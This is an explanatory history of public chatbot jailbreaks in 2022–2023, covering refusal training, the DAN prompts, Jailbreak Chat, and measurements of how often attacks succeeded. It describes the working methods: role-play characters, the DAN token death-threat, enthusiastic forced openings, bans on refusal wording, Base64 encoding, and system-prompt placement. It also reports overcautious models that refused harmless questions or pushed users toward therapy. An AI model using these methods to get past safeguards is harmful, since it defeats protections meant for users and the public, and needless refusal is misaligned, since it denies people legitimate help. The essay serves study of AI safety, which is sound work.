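# The public jailbreaks of 2022–2023 and how AI developers responded

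## How were chatbots trained to refuse, and what was known about it by late 2022?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Chatbot jailbreaks became public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and users got past its refusals within a day. Over the next year, users circulated prompts that made the chatbot answer as a character without rules, and in July 2023 researchers published strings of text, found by computer search, that worked on several companies' chatbots. Developers first patched individual prompts, then trained their models against known kinds of attack, and later added separate models to check the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

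The jailbreaks worked because of how chatbots had learned to refuse. Developers of that period mostly used human judgements of sample answers to make refusals more likely for certain kinds of request, rather than writing explicit rules about topics such as bombs or burglary. Harmlessness training is the general name for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data) meant to stop a model producing harmful output, and refusal training is the part that teaches the model to decline.

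### From predicting text to following instructions

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. The developer runs a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-3, an OpenAI model and a forerunner of ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters. Pretraining gives a model fluency and a lot of knowledge, but no particular tendency to follow instructions.

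In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example of the gap between predicting text and following instructions. They asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. That is a reasonable prediction, since one writing exercise often follows another on a web page, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a story.

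Their remedy had three steps, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step the contractors stopped writing and started judging. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers that the model had produced. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The number has a definite meaning when one compares two answers, A and B, to the same prompt:

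P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the scores are equal, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer A. A 2-point lead for A raises that to 88%, and a 4-point lead raises it to 98%.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept it from changing too much from the model of the first step, because a language model trained only for high scores will find answers that score well without being good. Steps two and three together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, because the reward model is fitted to people's preferences.

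This training worked very well for its purpose. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The training also took little computing, with the supervised and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model using less than 2% as much as pretraining.

OpenAI's InstructGPT models were not trained to refuse. When a user's request conflicted with avoiding harm, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training. They wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually did as the user said, even where that could lead to real harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers thought the same techniques could teach refusal but left that for later, partly because harm depends on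 context. For instance, someone building a filter for abusive language has a good use for abusive sentences.

### How training rewards a refusal

Anthropic took up that task the same spring. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, collecting separate data for each goal. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked the model for assistance with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers at every turn. For harmlessness, the workers did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that the failures can be measured or fixed, and they picked the *more harmful* answer.

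A worker might ask a language model for help planning a bank robbery and get two answers, one that starts on a plan and one that declines. The worker marks the plan as more harmful. That comparison goes into the training data for the reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model), which shifts slightly towards scoring the refusal higher. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model gives low scores to answers that comply with such requests and high scores to answers that decline them. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model gets a high score when it happens to decline such a request, and the algorithm makes it more likely to decline similar ones.

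Refusal training makes a chatbot more likely to refuse the requests that people thought to write down, and any others the model treats as similar.

Bai and colleagues suspected that a sentence like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on the red-teaming prompts, since the model only had to recognise a harmful request, which is simpler than learning to be useful. (The same sentence appears in guidelines OpenAI published in February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), it is how ChatGPT should respond to a user who asks for porn.) Some of Anthropic's early models were so cautious that they recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure, and the team had to raise the share of helpfulness prompts in training to make the models useful again.

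The two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a flat refusal is close to the best answer in the harmlessness data and close to the worst in the helpfulness data. Reward models trained on a mixture could handle both, and larger ones did so better. Because workers collecting the harmlessness data always chose the worse answer, their conversations steadily deteriorated, so the data had many examples of what to avoid and hardly any of a thoughtful reply to a bad request. The harmlessness dataset was also smaller, with about 44,000 comparisons against 118,000 for helpfulness.

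No one defined harm very tightly, either. Bai and colleagues let the workers use their own intuitions, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Anthropic next tried to make its assistant less evasive. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with AI feedback. A language model first criticised and rewrote harmful answers, then judged which of two answers was less harmful, using a short list of written principles for both steps. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before, and the resulting assistant was almost never evasive and tended to explain its objections.

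### What red teaming had found

The largest public test of such training before ChatGPT also came from Anthropic. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in open-ended conversation. The workers made 38,961 attacks without knowing which of twelve models they were talking to. The team had built four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters).

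The plain model's prompt contained only one sample conversation, to show the format. The prompted model was given 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The rejection-sampling model generated 16 answers each time, and the worker saw only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. The RLHF model was trained with the reinforcement learning described above.

Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of attacks by having workers rate their own from 0 to 4, and by taking the lowest harmlessness score that the reward model gave any answer in each conversation. On the second measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no change with size. The prompted model was no safer than the plain one, which surprised the team because the same prompt had done well on fixed test questions. The rejection sampling models were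 the hardest to attack overall, but the team's impression was that this was largely because their answers were evasive.

The headline finding about size appears only in the harmlessness score, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to maximise, as Ganguli and colleagues point out in a footnote. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, but those ratings are not very reliable either. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks again, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the question was a plain yes or no. The study therefore gives some evidence that RLHF made models harder to break, but rather weak evidence that the advantage would grow with scale.

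Even the better-defended models behaved badly in a minority of conversations. Workers counted about 35% of their attacks across all the models as successes, but this figure is not the failure rate of RLHF, because nearly half of all attacks targeted the largest prompted model and about 7,900 targeted the RLHF models.

Of the limitations that Ganguli and colleagues listed, the most relevant to later jailbreaks is that the released data lacked some successful kinds of attack that a few employees had found through informal red teaming. In one kind, which they called roleplay attacks, the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. The RLHF model complied and produced offensive text. Ganguli and colleagues explain this as an exploitation of the model's helpfulness, since a helpful assistant plays a part when asked. The published collection lacked this technique even though hundreds of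 paid workers had made tens of thousands of attempts. None of the workers asked for malicious code either, although the models had seen computer code in training. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, in some cases by filling in the same template repeatedly.

So at least one developer had described role-play jailbreaks in print before ChatGPT came out. People later disagreed about how much OpenAI's staff had known about them.

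### Average-case and worst-case safety

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but that "it will sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". It had also added a separate content filter to the interface to warn about or block some unsafe material, and it expected the filter to miss some unsafe material and flag some safe material.

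A model that sometimes fails to refuse harmful requests might fail on a small share of them, more or less at random. Or certain ways of asking might work nearly every time, but most people have not found them. Average-case safety concerns the first possibility and describes how often the model fails over a typical range of inputs. Worst-case safety concerns the second and describes how badly the model fails on the most damaging input anyone can find.

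A high score on the average is weaker protection than it sounds, even without any clever phrasing. Suppose that a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and that each attempt is independent of the others, like a roll of a thousand-sided die. The chance that it refuses 1,000 attempts in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

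1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A tenfold better model, which refuses 99.99% of the time, brings the figure for 1,000 attempts down to about 10%, and an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts is back at 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, which generally makes matters worse for the developer. People change their wording after a refusal and keep what works. Once somebody finds a phrasing that succeeds nine times out of ten, everyone who copies it has the same odds, whatever the average refusal rate is. Yet if that phrasing makes up one in every 10,000 requests in a test, it lowers the measured refusal rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

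The 2022 evaluations measured the average case. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models, and that eliminating bad behaviour in the worst case was a clear next step. They also worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface". Ouyang and colleagues tested mainly on prompts from OpenAI's customers, few of whom were trying to make the models fail. *Constitutional AI* reports a harmfulness score averaged over 256 answers to each of 64 hostile prompts. The red-teaming study came closest to a worst-case test, because its workers were trying to cause failures and it kept the worst answer in each conversation. But its main comparison averaged those worst answers over all the attacks, so a highly effective technique used by only one worker would hardly have changed the result.

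OpenAI's launch post similarly emphasized ordinary use. It invited the public to report novel risks, but expressed particular interest in harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". Users also tried adversarial prompts. About a million people signed up within roughly a week of the launch, according to the news article *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. If each of them had made one harmful request, a model that refused 99.9% of the time would have complied with about 1,000.

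## What happened after ChatGPT's release in November 2022?

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the jailbreaks that users found on the day of ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022. Users mostly tested the chatbot with requests like how to hotwire a car or make methamphetamine. They usually put the request inside another task, such as writing a story scene or a poem or acting a part, and ChatGPT gave the instructions as dialogue or verse.

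Other users gave the chatbot a reason to answer. One prompt told ChatGPT that it was in "filter improvement mode", an invented setting in which it should answer forbidden questions instead of giving a warning. Another asked for examples of bad AI answers, supposedly to help make language models safer. When one user used that pretext to ask how people might get around a chatbot's safeguards, ChatGPT's list included playing an evil character and the filter improvement mode. Some excuses failed, such as one user's claim to need the information to make a novel accurate.

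By 4 December the programmer Simon Willison had called this "a new AI game" in the title of a blog post. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander took it more seriously and soon published broader interpretations of what had happened.

Mowshowitz had already noticed signs that OpenAI was adding safeguards. On 5 December another user retested the methods, asking each time how to hotwire a car. A short instruction to switch to an unsafe mode had worked the day before, but now ChatGPT replied that it had only its default mode. The longer filter improvement prompt still worked, and so did poems, rap and dialogue, though not every time. Other people had reported success with telling ChatGPT to ignore its content filter, but that no longer seemed to work.

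Records like these are hard to interpret. ChatGPT's output is partly random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail a minute later, and a couple of failures don't prove that OpenAI changed anything. But the model was also changing quickly. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating it every week, according to the paper's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023).

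### DAN and its successors

The best-known jailbreak of the period appeared on Reddit in mid-December. It was posted by walkerspider, a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave reporters only the name Walker. He had seen other users make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl", and some were building deliberately evil versions, but he wanted a neutral one. He told Getahun (*Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023) that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing.

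The prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "do anything now", an AI with no rules. ChatGPT was to answer each question twice, once normally and once as DAN, and the user would remind it to stay in character if it slipped. When Walker asked for its thoughts on Hitler, the normal answer was that a text-based AI has no opinions. The DAN answer acknowledged Hitler's atrocities but called him a product of his time. Users also got DAN to blame the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination and to give an exact minute when AI would become too smart for humans to control.

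Sources disagree about who posted DAN first. The Washington Post, Getahun and Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* all credit walkerspider. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits another Reddit user, Seabout, with the first guide to making a DAN, on 15 December, but the prompt it quotes has the same wording as the one the Post attributes to walkerspider. In a screenshot of walkerspider's conversation published by Kotaku, DAN gives the date as 14 December, which would place the conversation a day before Seabout's guide. This is weak evidence, because the chatbot was playing a character who makes things up. Still, walkerspider probably wrote the prompt, and Seabout may have repeated it in a guide.

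Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT would accept the role but still refuse certain questions, including ones about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole and began to rewrite the prompt. According to Know Your Meme, DAN 2.0 came out on 16 December 2022 and DAN 3.0 on 9 January 2023. The user who wrote an intermediate version noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", led ChatGPT to drop the character.

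DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February, added a threat. ChatGPT started with 35 points, called tokens, lost four each time it refused, and would cease to exist if it ran out. The threat was empty because users cannot switch ChatGPT off, but a model trained to continue text plausibly may well respond to a death threat by complying, as the computer scientist Luis Ceze explained to The Washington Post.

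DAN 5.0 made jailbreaking mainstream news. A tweet about it on 5 February got almost 7,300 likes in a day, and CNBC, Kotaku, Vice, Insider and the Post ran stories over the next week or two.

The DAN 5.0 prompt worked inconsistently. SessionGloomy's screenshots showed ChatGPT endorsing violence and discrimination when asked for a sentence that broke OpenAI's rules. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell reported that ChatGPT readily took on the role and seemed afraid of losing tokens, but would not help him steal candy from a gas station. He counted two Reddit comments saying the prompt failed for every one saying it worked. ChatGPT also agreed to be DAN for a Vice reporter, then declined to say the worst word it knew. People seldom post screenshots of their failures, so the collections of successes that spread online probably made DAN look more reliable than it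 was.

DAN 5.0 may also have been getting less effective as the reporters tried it. *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, by Tangermann, quotes an update in which SessionGloomy wrote that OpenAI had possibly weakened the prompt, though this was unconfirmed. On 7 February users posted DAN 6.0 and SAM ("simple DAN"), a version only a few lines long.

### A public library of jailbreaks

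Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, started a website called Jailbreak Chat. Metz (2023) reports in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors could copy a prompt instead of inventing one or searching through old threads, and they could also submit new prompts and vote on how well each worked.

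OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Albert told VentureBeat (*Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*) that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for earlier models worked on it. He also said that OpenAI usually didn't patch jailbreaks very quickly, and that most stopped working because of further fine-tuning or a new model. He built one that worked on GPT-4 in about a day, with inspiration from another student, Vaibhav Kumar. Kumar's own technique still worked on GPT-4, but he told Tech Monitor that the answers it produced were somewhat less vicious than before.

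A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, although it might warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its policies. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering paying people to find weaknesses. The company was also adding successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, according to a passage that Willison (2023) posted in March. O'Brien (2023) reported in *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* that several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed in May to supply models for a public hacking test with White House support.

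Meanwhile, users kept noting which jailbreaks had stopped working. One user, who kept a copy of a DAN prompt online, wrote in *The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt* that it worked almost constantly in April 2023, on both GPT-3.5 (the original model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4, but barely at all in May. In PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot*, a journalist tried a published jailbreak from the security company Adversa on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, and it failed on all three.

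### Why people did it

In interviews about jailbreaking, most of the people who discussed their motives said it was fun. Asked about its purpose, one replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in online discussions and asking each for more names. Some worked at Microsoft or Google, several were academics, and one did inventory at a weed farm.

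The attackers were also curious about what the models could do, and many were worried. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control, because a clever opponent could break its safeguards at once. Others hoped for attention on social media or a job in the field. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and they expected that a prompt that worked one day might fail the next.

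The interviews are good evidence about the people who shared jailbreaks openly. They can't show how many others wanted jailbreaks for fraud or worse, because such people were unlikely to agree to a recorded interview. Inie and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime.

The makers of DAN also complained that ChatGPT refused too much. Walker told Getahun that its restrictions were blocking content that probably should have been allowed. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, supported restrictions but found ChatGPT's too tight. The maker of DAN 6.0 objected to what he saw as political bias, though Vice countered that the restrictions were meant to keep the model from promoting hate speech and conspiracy theories. Altman partly agreed with the complaint. In an interview quoted in Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he said that people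 were jailbreaking ChatGPT because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to give users enough control over it.

### How many prompts there were, and how well they worked

Screenshots and interviews can't show how often jailbreaks succeeded. The main measurement is in *Do Anything Now* by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

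The jailbreaks came from three Reddit forums (425 prompts), six Discord servers (469), three prompt-sharing websites (509) and two public datasets (2). Jailbreak Chat supplied 79 of them and stopped updating after May 2023. To identify jailbreaks, the researchers mostly relied on users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag. Three people independently checked a random sample of 400 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

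At least 803 accounts posted jailbreaks, and 79% of them posted only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most productive account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Many of the prompts were variants of one another. To sort them, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough, then used an algorithm to find groups with many links among their members. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which they call communities.

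About 91% of these communities had fewer than nine prompts, and on average only 42 days passed between their first and last posts. Larger ones lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. The community made up of the original DAN prompt and its close relatives lasted 276 days, from 8 January to 11 October 2023. Another, with longer prompts that combined several tricks, such as a pretend "developer mode", lasted 280 days.

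These lifespans measure how long people kept sharing a kind of prompt, not how long it worked. They can also be too short. For example, Walker posted DAN more than three weeks before the first copy in this collection.

To test how well the prompts worked, the team had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policies restricted, among them fraud, malware, hate speech, political lobbying and legal advice. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest communities, combined every prompt with every question, and tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts (13 × 30 × 11 × 5 × 5). An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question rather than refusing or just describing the topic. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

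The table gives the results for six models, averaged over the 13 uses.

| Model (developer) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

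The first column is surprisingly high. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the supposedly forbidden questions without a jailbreak because the list included many that it seldom refused, such as those about political lobbying, where it answered 97%. The averages therefore understate how much jailbreaks weakened the refusals that OpenAI had trained most firmly. For questions about illegal activity, GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with an average one and 100% with the best. For fraud, it rose from under 1% to 63% and then 100%.

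Five of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of the five had been online for over 240 days. A typical prompt was much less reliable. A prompt did not have to be popular to work well. Of 129 prompts sampled from the smaller communities, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. Longer prompts were not clearly more effective, even though jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts and tended to get longer over the year.

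The prompts also worked on models they were not written for. In a sample from one website, more than 92% of the jailbreaks were aimed at OpenAI's models, yet the best ones succeeded at least 91% of the time on models from Google and the other developers. This is an early example of transfer, in which an attack developed on one model succeeds on another.

The GPT-4 figures are hard to reconcile with Albert's estimate that fewer than 10% of his old jailbreaks still worked. Part of the gap may be due to the choice of prompts, since Shen and colleagues included some written after GPT-4 came out. Albert also did not define "worked", and he may have counted only prompts that succeeded on nearly everything. But even for illegal activity, where GPT-4 answered only about 1% of questions asked without a jailbreak, the average jailbreak raised the rate to 54%. Albert's figure was a rough impression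 from the first days of a new model, and the experiment is better evidence about the prompts that circulated over the whole year.

Users' impressions of when the jailbreaks stopped working don't quite match the measurements either. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version, and 10.3% on the November version. The prompts therefore worked almost as well in June as in March, although the user mentioned above found DAN working less well that spring. Both observations could be right, because Shen and colleagues tested fixed versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, and the ChatGPT website may have been running something different.

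The November fall in success rates applied mainly to known jailbreak prompts. The new version refused even harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, if they came with one of the old jailbreaks. It still answered about 42% of the test questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, the same as before. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreak prompts. When they changed the wording of the prompts slightly, the best one's success rate went back up from 48% to 86%.

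### What users got out of it

Jailbreakers mostly got offensive text, wild claims, and instructions already available in books and on the internet. The DAN prompt produced slurs, conspiracy theories, and a claim that aliens had landed on the White House lawn. With a prompt from Jailbreak Chat that cast it as an evil confidant, ChatGPT explained how to pick a lock. Other jailbreaks produced directions for making a Molotov cocktail. Tech Monitor, which obtained what it called crude instructions for a bomb, concluded in the spring of 2023 that jailbreaking was mostly "an exercise in juvenile goading".

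The answers were often unreliable, too. SessionGloomy found that DAN made up facts more often than ordinary ChatGPT did, as expected from prompts that told it to invent an answer when it didn't have one. According to Pero, a later version that played a Russian hacker produced nonsense that looked like malware. The success rates in the table don't capture this, since they count whether a model answered, regardless of whether the answer would have helped a criminal.

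Pero cites the security company Check Point, which reported that would-be cybercriminals were getting around OpenAI's restrictions to create phishing scams and malware. This is evidence of criminal intent and some output, but neither Pero nor Shen and colleagues trace a particular theft or injury to a jailbroken answer. Such harms may still have occurred, since a person who used ChatGPT to write a convincing scam email would have had no reason to post the screenshot, and the victim would have had no way to know that ChatGPT wrote it.

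Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed saw greater danger in products built on language models, where the output reaches someone other than the person who typed the prompt. One described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. After he told someone how to override its instructions, that person tried it, and the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded.

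## Why did role-play and disguised requests get past refusal training?

Users found the jailbreaks of 2022 and 2023 by trial and error. Some asked ChatGPT to play a character, others asked for a poem, and a few put the request in Morse code. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) traced these varied prompts to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

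### Competing objectives

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, instruction tuning rewards it for doing as the user says, and refusal training rewards it for declining harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by using a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text.

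In one simple method, the user tells the model to start its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless, and developers penalised their models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. A language model generates one token at a time, each based on all the text before it, including its own output. People rarely write an enthusiastic opening and then decline, so a refusal becomes unlikely after the phrase, and the model tends to answer the request.

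Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a model refuses a certain request 97% of the time, and that the enthusiastic phrase would open half of its complying answers but only one in 1,000 of its refusals. Among answers that open with the phrase, the ratio of compliance to refusal is

(0.03 × 0.5) / (0.97 × 0.001) ≈ 15

or about 15 to 1. A few cheerful words that have nothing to do with the harmful subject can turn a model that nearly always refuses into one that nearly always complies.

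In another method, the user tells the model not to use the wording that refusals usually contain, such as apologies and disclaimers. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it becomes less likely to produce those words and more likely to begin an answer. Once it has begun, its tendency to continue text in the same direction plausibly makes a sudden refusal less likely.

DAN used both kinds of pressure. The prompt gave ChatGPT many instructions for playing the character, and ChatGPT had been trained to follow instructions. The prompt also asked for answers that began with the character's name. The most plausible continuation after that name is whatever the character would say, and the prompt had already established that DAN had no rules.

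### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model learns to read and write in many forms that never came up when crowd workers were judging its answers to harmful requests. If someone puts a harmful request in one of those forms, the model may understand it and answer as if refusal training had never happened.

The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 (Anthropic's chatbot at the time) could follow instructions written in it, probably because they had seen so much of it in pretraining. The refusal data probably had none, since people rarely type that way. Wei and colleagues list many other forms that the models could follow but refusal training likely missed, including ciphers, swapped synonyms, less common languages, and odd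 output formats.

Mismatched generalization may also partly explain why DAN worked. The red-teaming data that Anthropic released in 2022 contained no role-play attacks of this kind, and if OpenAI's data was similar, ChatGPT had little training in refusing requests while playing a character.

With competing objectives, the model's tendency to refuse is triggered but another objective outweighs it, whereas with mismatched generalization the request hardly triggers that tendency at all.

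### Testing 30 methods

Wei and colleagues tested the theory by using it to design attacks. They ran 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in April and May 2023. One was a control that submitted each request as written, four were popular role-play prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat, and most of the rest were attacks the researchers devised, used alone or in combination.

The main set of 32 harmful requests included all 16 examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report and 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. This made the test hard for the jailbreaks, because the developers had used such examples to inform their safety training. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

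The researchers labelled every answer by hand because many were encoded or garbled. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and on topic, as failed if the model refused, and as unclear otherwise. Like Shen and colleagues, they did not score whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful.

The table shows how often some of the methods succeeded on the 32 requests.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
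|---|---|---|
| Request asked directly | 3% | 0% |
| AIM (role-play) | 75% | 0% |
| Developer mode (role-play) | 53% | 0% |
| Enthusiastic opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Largest combination of simple methods | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

AIM, which asks the model to play an immoral character, got GPT-4 to answer 24 of 32 requests and Claude to answer none. Three of the four prompts from Jailbreak Chat never worked on Claude, and the fourth worked on three requests. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play.

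That training also made Claude refuse a harmless question, to which the answer was "a unicorn", when it came inside a role-play prompt. So Claude seems to have learned to recognise the format of these jailbreaks more than the harm in the request. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 reacted similarly to old jailbreak prompts.

The training didn't protect Claude from the other methods either. Base64 worked on it slightly more often than on GPT-4, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded. The last row of the table represents an attacker who works through a list of methods until one succeeds, which takes patience but no special skill.

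The position of a prompt mattered as well as its content. In tests on GPT-4, a Jailbreak Chat prompt that cast the model as an evil confidant failed on every request when it was sent as an ordinary message. It succeeded 53% of the time when it was placed in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set a model's general behaviour. Ordinary ChatGPT users couldn't edit the system prompt, but companies that built products on GPT-4 could.

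With only 32 requests, each one changes a method's success rate by about three percentage points, and the researchers could have tuned their methods to this particular set. They checked this with 317 more requests written by GPT-4, which they didn't look at until they had collected the results. They kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. The three best methods did about as well as before or better. The largest combination succeeded on 93% of requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, while AIM succeeded on 86% with GPT-4 and 0% with Claude. At least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

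### How well the theory explains the results

Because a high success rate doesn't show why a method works, Wei and colleagues tested the theory by altering some of the methods in ways that should have made them fail if the theory was right.

Replacing the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting reduced the jailbreak's successes on GPT-4 from seven requests to two. Reversing the rules about refusal wording so that they encouraged apologies reduced successes from eight to zero. To work, an added instruction therefore has to make a refusal less likely. The second result is fairly convincing, but the first is a difference of only five requests and could partly be luck.

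The Base64 attack encoded both the request and the answer. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 34% to 9% when only the request was encoded, and to 6% when only the answer was, so unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think the encoded answer helps because a model's partly written answer influences whether it goes on to refuse, much as the enthusiastic opening does.

These experiments support the theory only indirectly, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so outsiders could not check whether it lacked Base64 or measure how strongly it rewarded following instructions. The categories are also very broad. A request for a poem could count as an unfamiliar form or as a creative task that competes with refusing, and it is hard to think of a jailbreak that fits neither category.

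Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) still called the theory a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not well understood. It added a third weakness, lack of robustness, meaning that refusal training may cover a harmful subject so thinly that small changes to the input can get an answer. It also added a category for attacks that exploit several weaknesses at once. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) examined small open models and found that successful jailbreaks made the internal representation of a harmful request more like that of a harmless one.

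### Would more capable models be safer?

GPT-4 resisted role-play better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The role-play prompt AIM succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4, compared with 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 was more vulnerable to requests encoded in Base64, because it could decode them, and it complied about a third of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to only one Base64 request in 32, and 91% of its answers were unclear because it couldn't decode the text. The most complex combinations of techniques also failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't follow them.

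Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem. Each new ability gives people another way to write a request, which refusal training must also cover. For example, GPT-4 was bad at reading a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they thought a later model might be able to.

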